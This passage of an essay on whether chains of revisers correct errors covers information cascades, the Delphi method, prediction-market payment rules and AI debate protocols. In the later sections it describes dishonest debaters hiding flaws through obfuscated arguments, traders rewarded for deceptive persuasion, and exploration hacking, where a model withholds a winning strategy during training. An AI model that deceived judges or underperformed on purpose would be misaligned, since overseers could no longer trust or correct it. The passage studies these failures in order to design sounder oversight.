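Suppose that the first two people have misleading evidence and the other eight have good evidence. If each piece is right 70% of the time, counting each piece once gives the correct answer a probability of 99.4%. Under the double counting described above, the tenth person is almost certain of the wrong answer. The tenth person always sides with the first unless all nine later pieces of evidence point the other way. The group is therefore wrong about as often as one person answering alone, but far more confident.

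Real people may not be so naive. Richardson et al. (2025) argue that people know speaking order affects how much they can learn from a series of witnesses, and allow for it. Showing each reviser only the latest statement of confidence would also prevent this double counting, since they would have just one earlier statement to combine with their own evidence.

### How much people copy in experiments

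Anderson and Holt tested cascade theory in the laboratory in 1997, using coloured balls drawn from one of two urns. Participants took turns guessing which urn it was. They often followed a run of earlier guesses even when their own ball pointed to the other urn, as the theory predicts. However, people copy less consistently than the theory implies.

Goeree and colleagues ran longer versions in 2007, with 20 or 40 people per sequence and payment for correct guesses. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reports that when about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of the next guesses were wrong too. When about 64% of earlier guesses were wrong, 57% of the next ones were. Wrong guesses became less common in both cases because people relied on their own evidence more than a rational person should have. That cost them some money but gave later participants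 more information.

Van de Rijt makes a similar point about Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, which are famous for showing that people conform. Participants judged which of three lines matched another line, after hearing several actors give the same obviously wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time, and 9% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. A wrong answer can't keep its majority if 37% or fewer of the people who hear it repeat it.

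Mistakes can still spread. *Error Cascades in Observational Learning* describes a 2008 experiment in which three players took turns guessing how many coins they held in total. A player was more likely to make a mistake when the earlier players were more likely to have made one.

*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2020) provides the strongest experimental evidence for the pessimistic view. Participants answered questions with two options, such as which of two shapes was larger, which painting was by van Gogh, or whether the French Revolution began in 1776 or 1789. In one condition they answered in turn and could see how many earlier people had chosen each option, and in the other they answered without this information. The laboratory groups had 10 to 14 people, according to the European University Institute's summary,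 *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020).

The main analysis covers 25 questions that most people answered correctly when working alone. Over eight sessions, independent voting produced a correct majority in 179 of 200 cases, and sequential voting in 160. Seeing earlier votes nearly doubled the number of wrong majorities, from 21 to 40. Sequential voting did worse in seven sessions and tied in the other.

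Individual votes nevertheless became more accurate when people could see earlier ones. Yang and Grenier explain in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices* how both results can be true, using an example with three groups of three people. Without influence, two people in each group are right, so six of the nine votes and all three majorities are correct. With influence, two groups become unanimously right, but their majorities were already correct. In the third, the person who is wrong votes first and one other person follows, which makes the majority wrong. Seven of the nine votes are now correct, but only two of the three majorities are.

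An online experiment then tested whether larger groups would recover. In groups of 100, early mistakes disappeared on easy questions, but on hard ones an early wrong majority was still there after the hundredth vote. Frey and van de Rijt also found that earlier votes influenced the second fifty people more than the first fifty, so an early lead became harder to overturn as the tally grew. Earlier votes had less influence when people were paid only for their own answers than under a mixed payment scheme, but they still had some.

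Sequential voting can do better than independent voting on questions that most people get wrong. In groups of 100, the majority was correct on 30% of such questions with sequential voting and 9% with independent voting. If most people share a misconception, a large independent vote will almost always confirm it, whereas a sequence sometimes starts with the few who know better. The experiments included few questions of this kind, and online groups of 15 showed no such benefit, but these are the questions on which an overseer most needs help.

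### The Music Lab dispute

Matthew Salganik ran the Music Lab experiments at Columbia University under the sociologist Duncan Watts. In *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*, he describes the puzzle behind them, which is that hit songs are far more successful than average ones, yet nobody seems able to predict which songs will become hits.

In two experiments published in 2006, Salganik and colleagues let visitors to a website listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download any they liked. They divided most visitors among eight "worlds", where each visitor saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The researchers used the choices of the other visitors, who saw no download counts, to measure each song's quality. The eight worlds ended with different rankings. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite this result as evidence that a few early choices can determine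 what everyone else does.

Van de Rijt reanalysed the data and reached a different conclusion. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the songs' quality. In the first experiment, the correlation rose in all eight worlds, from an average of 0.63 to 0.78. That is close to the 0.79 he found for samples of the same size from visitors who saw no counts. In the second experiment, it rose in seven worlds, from an average of 0.57 to 0.66, but the comparison figure was 0.75. The second experiment listed songs in order of popularity, so visitors had to scroll down to find the unpopular ones, which may be why the correlation stayed further below the comparison figure.

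Salganik and Watts tested a harsher disturbance in 2008. In two worlds, they reversed the download counts partway through, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular, and so on down the list. This put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs of songs that swapped counts. Van de Rijt found that the worse song's lead shrank in all 20 pairs, but the experiment ended before the recovery was complete. Among later visitors in one world, the song that had been most popular before the reversal beat the one that had been least popular by only one download, 75 to 74. In the other world, it won by 99 to 58.

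Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people and seven pairs of options, including wallpaper designs, songs and environmental proposals. Between 31% and 41% of people preferred the inferior option when they saw no votes. He gave that option a false lead of about 93% of the votes. The first hundred people chose it about half the time, the next hundred somewhat less often, and it eventually lost its majority in all seven cases.

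That result is impressive, but it is mostly evidence about taste. "Inferior" here means less popular among people who saw no votes, and only one of the seven questions had a factually correct answer. Participants also earned a dollar whatever they chose, so they had no financial reason to defer to the crowd. In their later experiment, Frey and van de Rijt found that some wrong majorities on factual questions lasted.

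### Why some wrong majorities last

Under van de Rijt's test, a wrong majority can last only if, at some level of popularity, people choose the wrong answer at least as often as earlier people did. If 90% of earlier people chose it and 77% of the next group do, its share will fall and the group after that will feel less pressure to choose it.

Frey and van de Rijt turn this into a model in which the odds that the next vote is correct are

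((1 − d) / d) × e^(s(2p − 1))

where d is the share of people who get the question wrong when alone, p is the share of earlier votes that are correct, and s is the strength of social influence. Suppose that s is 3 and only 19% of earlier votes are correct. On a question that 40% of people get wrong alone, 19% of the next votes will also be correct, so the wrong majority sustains itself. If only 30% get it wrong alone, about 27% of the next votes will be correct, and the group will gradually recover. With s at 4, a wrong majority can survive on that easier question too. With s at 2, the model has no lasting wrong majority on any question that most people get right alone.

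Hard questions may be doubly vulnerable to early errors, because people also seem to copy more when a question is difficult. Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland found that people conformed more on challenging tasks and copied more in larger groups.

Whether an early error lasts also depends on how people respond to a majority. In Yang and Grenier's model, each person gives some weight to their own judgment and the rest to the crowd. If people copied the crowd in proportion, choosing an option 60% of the time when 60% had chosen it, any weight on their own judgment would eventually undo a false start. Lock-in requires them to favour the majority disproportionately. With Yang and Grenier's response curve, if 30% of people get a question wrong alone, a wrong majority can last only if people give the crowd more than about 73% of the weight. If 40% get it wrong alone, the threshold falls to about 67%.

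This model helps to reconcile the experiments, since it allows the same group to settle into being either mostly right or mostly wrong. Yang and Grenier looked for this pattern in four earlier experiments, using questions that 40% to 60% of people answered correctly on their own. In the three experiments with sequential voting, groups that could see earlier votes tended to end up either mostly right or mostly wrong. In the fourth, everyone answered first and then revised at the same time, and the groups did not split this way. However, that experiment had only two rounds of revision, and the model predicts a split after more rounds.

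Seeing the alternatives may matter even more for chains. In another version of his long experiment, van de Rijt showed people only the options that two randomly selected earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen the same one, the computer recorded that choice automatically. With a false lead of 93%, about 87% of people at the start therefore had no choice. The inferior option kept its majority on two of the seven questions, although it had lost on all seven when everyone could see both options.

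A chain restricts access in a similar way, because once someone overwrites a correct answer, a later reviser has to think of it again. This is easy enough for the position of Berlin on a map, but much harder for the only valid way to complete a proof.

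## The case that revisers need a reason to disagree

In many of the experiments described so far, people had nothing to gain by finding a mistake. Even people who want to be right may not care about informing others. In Banerjee's restaurant example, the second person loses nothing by following the first, although the people after her then can't learn what her own tip was. A third view of successive correction is that a chain of revisers finds its errors only if somebody gains by exposing them. Economists and AI researchers have proposed several ways to create that incentive.

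### Paying revisers for improvements

The economist Robin Hanson devised the market scoring rule, a payment scheme that suits a chain of revisers working on a probability. The organiser posts a starting probability that some event will happen, and each reviser may change it. Once the outcome is known, each reviser receives the score of their new probability minus the score of the one it replaced. Under the logarithmic score, a probability p scores ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

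Suppose the shared estimate is 0.5 and a reviser believes the true probability is 0.8.

| Reviser's new value | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't | Payment the reviser expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.34 | −0.51 | +0.17 |
| 0.8 | +0.47 | −0.92 | +0.19 |
| 0.9 | +0.59 | −1.61 | +0.15 |
| 0.99 | +0.68 | −3.91 | −0.24 |

The reviser does best by reporting exactly what they believe. Copying the old value earns nothing, and exaggerating can be expensive.

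Hanson's rule also pays people to contradict a predecessor. In the earlier cascade example, each person's evidence was right 70% of the time. Under the rule, a first person whose evidence favours A moves the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.7. If the second person's evidence also favours A, they move it to 0.84 and expect to earn 0.057. If their evidence counts against A, they move it back to 0.5 and expect to earn 0.087. Either way, their estimate reveals their evidence, so no cascade forms.

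The organiser pays each reviser by how much they improve on the previous reviser's score, so the total bill stays small. A chain that starts at 0.5 never costs more than ln 2, or about 0.69, however many people take part. But this leaves little money for small corrections. Someone who rightly moves 0.79 to 0.80 expects to earn 0.0003, so if checking takes any effort, they may not bother.

Whether people report honestly also depends on how their evidence is related. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) notes that such markets reliably reward honest reports when each person's evidence is independent of the others', given the truth.

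### When nobody learns the outcome

Hanson's rule can only score estimates against a known outcome. An election provides one, but people may never find out whether an AI system's research plan was sound, or what would have happened under a different policy.

An organiser could instead score each reviser against another reviser's report, but this creates new reasons to lie. If the other reviser can see the report, exaggerating may raise the score, because two people who agree on a confident number score higher than two who agree on an uncertain one. If the other reviser can't see it, a reviser may score higher by moving their report towards what everyone believed at the start.

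Srinivasan, Karger and Chen use the last reviser's report as a stand-in for the truth. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The last few revisers receive a flat fee. Everyone before them receives the average of what Hanson's rule would pay under the two possible outcomes, weighted by the final report. Someone who moved the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.33 if the final report is 0.9, and loses 0.22 if it is 0.5.

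Exaggerating stops increasing a person's reward because the last reviser has evidence from several people who came after the exaggerator, which outweighs the exaggeration. If each person has a yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' theorem requires six later revisers. Each person then does best by being honest, as long as everyone else is honest. If they all repeat the same number regardless of their evidence, nobody improves on anybody else's estimate, and they all earn nothing.

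The proof assumes that people start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly and hold independent evidence. Copies of a single language model probably would not hold independent evidence. If later revisers share a misconception, the market penalizes the person who corrects it. For example, someone who rightly moves an estimate from 0.8 to 0.2 loses 0.83 if later revisers move it back to 0.8. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the design on people and call such tests the most important next step.

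### Paying for changes of mind

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, applies the market idea to training an AI system whose answers people can't check directly. The procedure uses two models and a human:

1. The first model, the market maker, predicts what the human will believe about a question at the end of the procedure.
2. The second model, the trader, writes whatever argument it expects to change that prediction most.
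3. The market maker reads the argument and predicts again.
4. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing.
5. The human reads all the arguments and gives a final answer.

Training penalises the market maker for the gap between each of its predictions and the human's final belief. It rewards the trader for the size of each change. The developers then discard the trader and use the market maker to answer questions.

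Suppose the question is whether a program is safe to run, and the market maker starts with a prediction of 0.7. The trader points out that one function deletes files, and the prediction falls to 0.2, which earns the trader 0.5. The trader then shows that the function deletes only temporary files, and the prediction rises to 0.6, which earns another 0.4. If nothing else moves the prediction and the human also ends up at 0.6, training pushes the market maker to predict 0.6 from the start, which would leave the trader nothing to earn.

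Hubinger claims that the scheme allows a wider range of arguments than debate, because a trader can raise any argument that might change the human's mind, while a debate presents only the best case for each of two answers. Hubinger also borrows cross-examination from debate, so that a trader can question the version of itself that wrote an earlier argument. If that argument contained a lie, exposing it moves the prediction back and earns the trader a reward.

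Another claimed advantage over debate is that the trader has no need to plan ahead, because training rewards each argument only for its immediate effect. Hubinger suspects it is easier to check that a model isn't planning at all than to check how far ahead it plans. The scheme depends on the trader not planning, since a trader that did could earn more by releasing information in small pieces.

The main objection is that the prediction may settle on a wrong answer, because it settles when the human stops changing their mind. Hanson's rule rewards movement towards the truth, whereas the trader here gets the same reward for moving the prediction in either direction. The truth affects the result only through the human's final judgment. Suppose the program does delete important files, but the claim about temporary files is simple and the rebuttal takes forty pages of code that the human can't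 follow. The rebuttal doesn't change the human's mind, so the trader gets no reward for giving it, and the market maker learns to predict the human's mistake. Hubinger accepts that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones, and hopes that letting the trader question its earlier self will help.

Training might not settle. Once the market maker predicts the final belief perfectly, the trader earns nothing. The trader might then do better by choosing arguments at random, so that the market maker can't predict which ones the human will read. An early argument might also persuade the human to ignore all the later ones.

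### Two extensions of market making

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version on existing language models. In each trial, the same model played both roles. It gave an answer with reasons and a probability as market maker, then wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as trader. The trial ended after ten answers, or sooner if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

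The experiment covered 16 models and five sets of questions about common misconceptions, everyday knowledge and moral judgments. The models' last answers were more accurate than their first in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set and less accurate in 22, with changes ranging from a loss of 3.5 percentage points to a gain of 20. Qwen models gained 6 to 10 points on average, depending on the question set. GPT and Llama models gained 5 points or less on average, and both families lost about a point on one of the moral sets.

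This is only weak evidence that incentives help. No human took part, and the researchers prompted the models without training them, so the trader received no reward for changing the prediction and was only following an instruction to try. The first answer is also an easy baseline to beat, since it used much less computation. Gho and colleagues did not test a trader that was trying to deceive, although they note that rewarding a trader for shifting a prediction could encourage deception.

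*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) addresses that problem in theory. In its example, an event seems 10% likely. A persuasive claim raises the probability to 40%, but further context lowers it to 20%. On the logarithmic score, someone who has heard only the claim values it at 0.31, while someone who has also heard the context values the two together at 0.04. A supplier paid according to the listener's immediate opinion therefore earns more by leaving out the context.

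The proposed solution is to let copies of a model add information one after another, and to reward each contribution only at the end, according to how much it improved the decision as judged by someone who has seen all the information. In the example, the final probability is 20%. Judged by that probability, the claim made the forecast worse and scores -0.05, while the context scores 0.09. This gives the second copy a reason to correct the first. The scheme also works for choices among many options, not just yes-or-no questions.

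In equilibrium, the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably correct, and the others stay silent. The threat of correction would be enough to keep the first answer honest if corrections took few resources. But Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that a truth can go unsaid because defending it takes too many resources. Suppose a true claim would improve a decision by 1 point, a misleading rebuttal takes almost no resources, and answering the rebuttal takes 100 points' worth. A model that foresees the rebuttal will not make the claim. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for a related information market, but they have not measured whether their training scheme makes answers more accurate.

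### Keeping two answers alive

All these schemes still use a single shared estimate. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, keeps two answers in front of the judge until the end. It also gives the debaters a reason to disagree, because one debater's gain is the other's loss.

Debaters who narrow their dispute can help a judge check something far too long to read. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a large change to a computer program. One debater says that a function returns the wrong value, and the other traces through the function to defend it. The first then challenges a step in the trace that uses a library of existing code, and the second cites the library's documentation. The first replies that the documentation is for a different version of the library, so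 the judge only has to check a version number.

This can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose the debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The first debater states the sums of the two halves. If the total is wrong, either the two halves don't add up to it, which the judge can check with one addition, or at least one half is wrong. The other debater picks a wrong half, and the first must split it again. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge has done at most ten additions, compared with the 1,023 needed to work out the sum alone.

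Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited computing power, by watching two AI systems debate, can in principle settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the other's mistake.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

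Real debaters have limits that a dishonest debater can exploit. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater splits a false claim into parts so that neither side can tell which part is wrong.

One of Barnes's examples uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can show which without finding a factor, and the security of RSA encryption depends on how hard this is.

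Guessing will rarely find the error in a long debate. If one claim in ten is false at each step, and the debaters split the disputed claim six times, an honest debater who picks at random reaches the error once in a million debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation also arose unprompted in earlier experiments.

One earlier solution made the debater write out the whole argument in enough detail for a human to check any part of it. This closes the loophole, but narrowing the dispute then saves much less work.

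### Debating the probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change each side's task in prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, answers a question and splits the case for that answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to assign each subclaim a probability, not find the false one. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low and splits that subclaim in turn. The process repeats until a human can judge the remaining claim.

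The prover earns a reward in each round by showing that the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent, and in the last round by showing that they differ from the human's judgment. The reward is proportional to the size of the error, and the prover must have correctly identified the error's direction.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator says that each has a 90% chance of being true and that they can't all be true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator's 90% is too low by only 10 percentage points. If the prover uses the same trick again, the next error is likely to be about 1 point, so the prover gains very little. The estimator therefore wins, whereas an argument whose flaw nobody can find used to favour the dishonest side.

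An honest prover can still beat a dishonest estimator. If the estimator gives a true claim a low probability, it must either keep giving unreasonable numbers until the human contradicts them or change its numbers along the way. The prover gains in both cases, and rewards grow each round, so catching the estimator late makes up for any earlier losses.

The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover, but its method for constructing the estimator requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar estimator. The computation also grows very fast with the number of subclaims per round. Going from three to ten multiplies the theoretical bound by about seven million. And the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the estimator can still lose on a particular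 one.

### The assumption of stability

An honest prover also needs a stable argument, one in which small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, when each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the majority decides, a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong to overturn the verdict. The argument therefore has a ρ of 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study creates at most a 4% chance of a wrong conclusion. A proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, has a ρ of 100. If exactly one step is always wrong and nobody knows which, each step has a 1% chance of error, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong.

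The protocol can't tell a correct but fragile argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that an unstable question therefore gets no answer instead of a false one, and that the protocol isn't very useful if this happens to many important questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving mathematical claims to a proof checker such as Lean and saving debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

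An early version of the paper used a faulty definition of stability, which introduced an error into the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found the error and fixed it.

### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. The first debater again splits a claim into subclaims, but also says which of them are true. The second debater calculates the argument's fragility, ρ. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the first must defend it in the same way. At the end, a human judges one small claim.

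Suppose the first debater says that 66 of 99 papers support some conclusion, and the majority decides. If the conclusion is false, the debater must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. The second debater can therefore pick one of the 66 at random and find a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time, even with no idea which are false. If the first debater claims only 50 of the 99, a single error would reverse the majority, so the argument is too fragile and loses at once. The false argument about prime numbers also fails if the limit is below ten, because it depends on all ten ranges being free of factors.

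A lie has to get through all d rounds of the argument, and each debate catches it with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, this is only 1 in 64, but 300 separate debates would catch the lie about 99% of the time. Each debate ends with one question to the human, so this would take 300 questions. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking all of them down to the third level would take about 970,000.

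The new guarantee applies to each question separately. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the other side does. In the 2025 protocol, the estimator may instead need a different strategy for each dishonest prover. Li and colleagues expect the change to make training more stable.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking questions. The number of questions must grow in proportion to ρ^d. New rules therefore can't solve the problem of fragile arguments unless researchers find another way to use human judgment.

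Both protocols treat the human's verdict on the final small claim as correct, so a mistake that people make consistently would go uncorrected. Two debaters with the same blind spot could also miss the same error. Experiments with real judges have had mixed results.

All these incentives also assume a model will try to earn the reward. Buhl and colleagues warn of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a successful strategy during training so that training won't reinforce it. A debater capable of raising a decisive objection might never do so, and training can't reward an argument the model never makes. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out.

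## Whether revisers judge alone before they see the group's answer

An information cascade forms because people see earlier answers before they record their own evidence. One remedy is to ask everyone for a private judgment first, then show them the others' judgments and let them revise. The best-known procedure of this kind is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation began developing in the early 1950s.

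### How the Delphi method works

An organiser sends a question to a panel of experts, who answer separately and anonymously. If the answer is a number, the organiser then tells everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. Each expert keeps or changes their answer, and the organiser may repeat the process several times. The median of the last round becomes the group's answer. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organiser invites anyone outside the middle half to defend their answer or reconsider it.

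*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) gives a reason for each feature of the method. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people, and written summaries cut out irrelevant talk. Because the final answer is the median of the panel's estimates, the panel never has to agree, so people feel less pressure to conform.

Delphi records everyone's private answer, so an organiser who suspects that the feedback did harm can go back to the first-round median. A chain of ten people doesn't allow this, because only the first person answers before seeing another answer.

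*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after further questionnaires they ranged from 167 to 360. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2, but nobody could check whether the experts had moved closer to the truth.

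### Whether feedback makes the group more accurate

In 1968, Dalkey's team at RAND ran experiments using almanac questions with known answers, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, answered alone, saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers, and then answered again.

Over 220 questions, the group's median became more accurate on 89, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. When the median moved, it became more accurate 64% of the time. None of the eleven groups had more questions where the median got worse than questions where it improved. But the improvement in accuracy was small compared with how much the answers converged.

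Dalkey also compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion. Ten graduate students answered half of a set of twenty questions by each method. The questionnaires gave the better answer on 13 questions and discussion on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, 23 people revised their answers after seeing the median, then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. The anonymous feedback improved eight medians and worsened four, while the later discussion improved nine and worsened eight.

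Gene Rowe and George Wright later reviewed the published comparisons in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999).

| Delphi compared with | Studies favouring Delphi | Studies favouring the alternative | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers, averaged or otherwise pooled | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 | 1 | 2 |

If neither method were better, a split of 12 to 2 or wider in Delphi's favour would happen less than 1% of the time. A split of at least 5 to 1 would happen about 11% of the time, so the evidence that Delphi beats discussion is weaker. These counts give a tiny study the same weight as a large one and don't show how big the advantage was. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, so its sequence of questionnaires may matter less than having some structure.

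Sackman (1974), also at RAND, judged the Delphi method by the standards of experimental psychology in *Delphi Assessment* and concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps for informal use.

It is also unclear what feedback the organiser should give. In Dalkey's first experiment, the organisers passed on people's reasons as well as the numbers. Accuracy peaked in the second round and then fell, but the experiment had no control group to show whether the reasons caused the decline. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) cites a 1974 study by Best in which a group that received both reasons and statistics was more accurate than one that received only statistics. It also reports that Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) found that either kind of feedback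 improved accuracy compared with none.

### Who changes their mind

People moving towards the median doesn't by itself change the median, so something else must account for the gains in its accuracy. If everyone below the median moves up to it and everyone above moves down to it, the answers all agree but the median stays the same.

Dalkey's explanation is that people who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than people who changed them. Suppose the true answer is 100. Five panellists average 110 and keep their answers. The other five average 170, so the whole panel averages 140. If those five move halfway to the panel's average, they average 155, and the panel's average drops to 132.5. The panel has moved towards the truth although nobody has learned anything new about the subject. Mayer and Heck found a similar mechanism in chains, where people who know little leave the answer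 to those who know more.

If the stubborn panellists instead average 170 and the flexible ones 110, the same movement raises the panel's estimate from 140 to 147.5. Delphi therefore depends on stubborn people being right more often than flexible ones.

Dalkey found that how far people changed their answers was predicted both by how far their first answer was from the median and by how far it was from the truth. He describes these as two forces pulling on a person's opinion. The "pull of the median" was much stronger. The pull of the truth may have arisen because a second look brought to mind things that people had overlooked.

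He also thought that the panels converged too much. In the first round, the average error of the median rose in proportion to the spread of the answers, so close agreement was a fairly good sign of accuracy on average, though a poor guide to any single question (the correlation was 0.26). After feedback, the error was larger for any given spread, so a panel that reached a narrow range of answers through feedback would probably be further from the truth than one that had the same range in the first round. Using data from expert panels whose forecasts could later be checked, Cooke (2025) concludes in *Wisdom or Madness* that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel performs.

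Dalkey proposed reducing the median's influence by telling each person only where their answer ranked in the group, for example higher than 80% of the answers. They would then know that their answer was unusual without having a number to copy. He also suggested skipping the second round when the first answers were likely to be good, because very accurate medians tended to get worse. Answers also tend to get worse in a chain of revisers when most are already right.

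Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, tried to separate the influence of the majority from the influence of the truth. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future. After answering, each person saw 6 to 18 other answers with reasons. Two-thirds of those answers always contradicted the person's own, so the majority was right whenever the person was wrong, and wrong otherwise.

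People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often. Confidence made no detectable difference, which weakens the hope that people who know they are right will stand firm. The size of the majority also mattered. People changed their answers less often in groups of ten than in groups of seven, then more often again as groups grew to nineteen. But group size had no effect on how much accuracy improved, measured as beneficial revisions minus harmful ones, so a larger majority could change more minds without making the group any more accurate.

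Anonymity does not remove all the pressure to agree, either. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright argue that some of it remains in Delphi, and that panellists may treat confidence as a sign of status even though it is a poor guide to expertise. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a multiple-choice version of Delphi in which people still influenced each other substantially, even though they saw only a summary of the group's answers and had an incentive to admit ignorance.

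### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Two later experiments, one by Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) and the other by Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017), are often cited on opposite sides of this question. In both, people gave private estimates before seeing anyone else's.

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012) describes the 2011 experiment, in which 144 students in Zurich, in twelve sessions of twelve, answered six questions about geography and crime, such as the population density of Switzerland. They answered each question five times. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, on two they saw the average from the previous round, and on two they saw every answer so far. They earned money in each round for getting close to the truth.

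Seeing other people's answers narrowed the spread without significantly improving the group's estimate. As the answers bunched together, the true value ended up nearer the edge of their range, and people became more confident. The researchers concluded that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds.

Gürçay and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 similar questions. Some students worked alone throughout, while others answered alone, discussed the question online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and then answered again. Individual answers became significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions after discussion, and on none without it. In one discussion group, for example, the typical error in estimating the height of the world's tallest building fell from 1,723 feet to 1,148.

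But the two experiments measured different things. Gürçay and colleagues measured how far individual answers were from the truth, while the Zurich researchers looked at the error of the group's average. A simple identity connects the two:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the answers

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people move towards their shared average of 120.

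| Stage | Answers | Squared error of the average | Variance | Average squared error of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 60, 120, 180 | 400 | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| After moving halfway to the average | 90, 120, 150 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| After moving three-quarters of the way | 105, 120, 135 | 400 | 150 | 550 |

Individual error falls by four-fifths, but the error in the group's average does not change. By the last row, the truth lies outside the range of answers. Both research teams could describe this table accurately, one as a large improvement and the other as a group that has confidently settled on the wrong number. The group's answer matters more for oversight, because an overseer has to act on one answer.

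Another problem with the Zurich experiment is that it showed participants the ordinary average of the answers, which a few enormous guesses pulled upwards. That average was closer to the truth than people's own first answers in only 21% of cases. In their analysis, the researchers averaged the logarithms of the answers instead, which limits the effect of huge guesses, and the result was closer 77% of the time.

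If five people answer 100, 200, 400, 800 and 10,000, their ordinary average is 2,300, while the average of their logarithms corresponds to about 577. If everyone then moves to 2,300, the group does much better when the truth is 2,000 and much worse when it is 500. Mavrodiev and colleagues simulated this kind of influence and found that it could help or harm, depending on how accurate and how varied the first answers were. They therefore argue that whether social influence is good or bad for crowds in general is the wrong question.

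The Zurich experiment was also small, with only 24 group answers in each condition. In Dalkey's experiments, feedback improved 64% of the medians that moved. At that rate, about 15 of the 24 Zurich answers would have improved, but chance alone would produce at least that many about 15% of the time. Feedback could therefore have helped modestly even though the experiment found no significant improvement.

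Becker, Brackbill and Centola looked at the group's average, as the Zurich researchers had, but changed whose answers people could see. They placed people in networks where each person saw the average answer of their neighbours. When everyone had the same number of neighbours, so that nobody was central, the group's estimate improved. In such a network, the average would stay the same if everyone were equally willing to revise, but people who revise less have more influence on it. The estimate improved because people with better answers revised less, as in Dalkey's panels.

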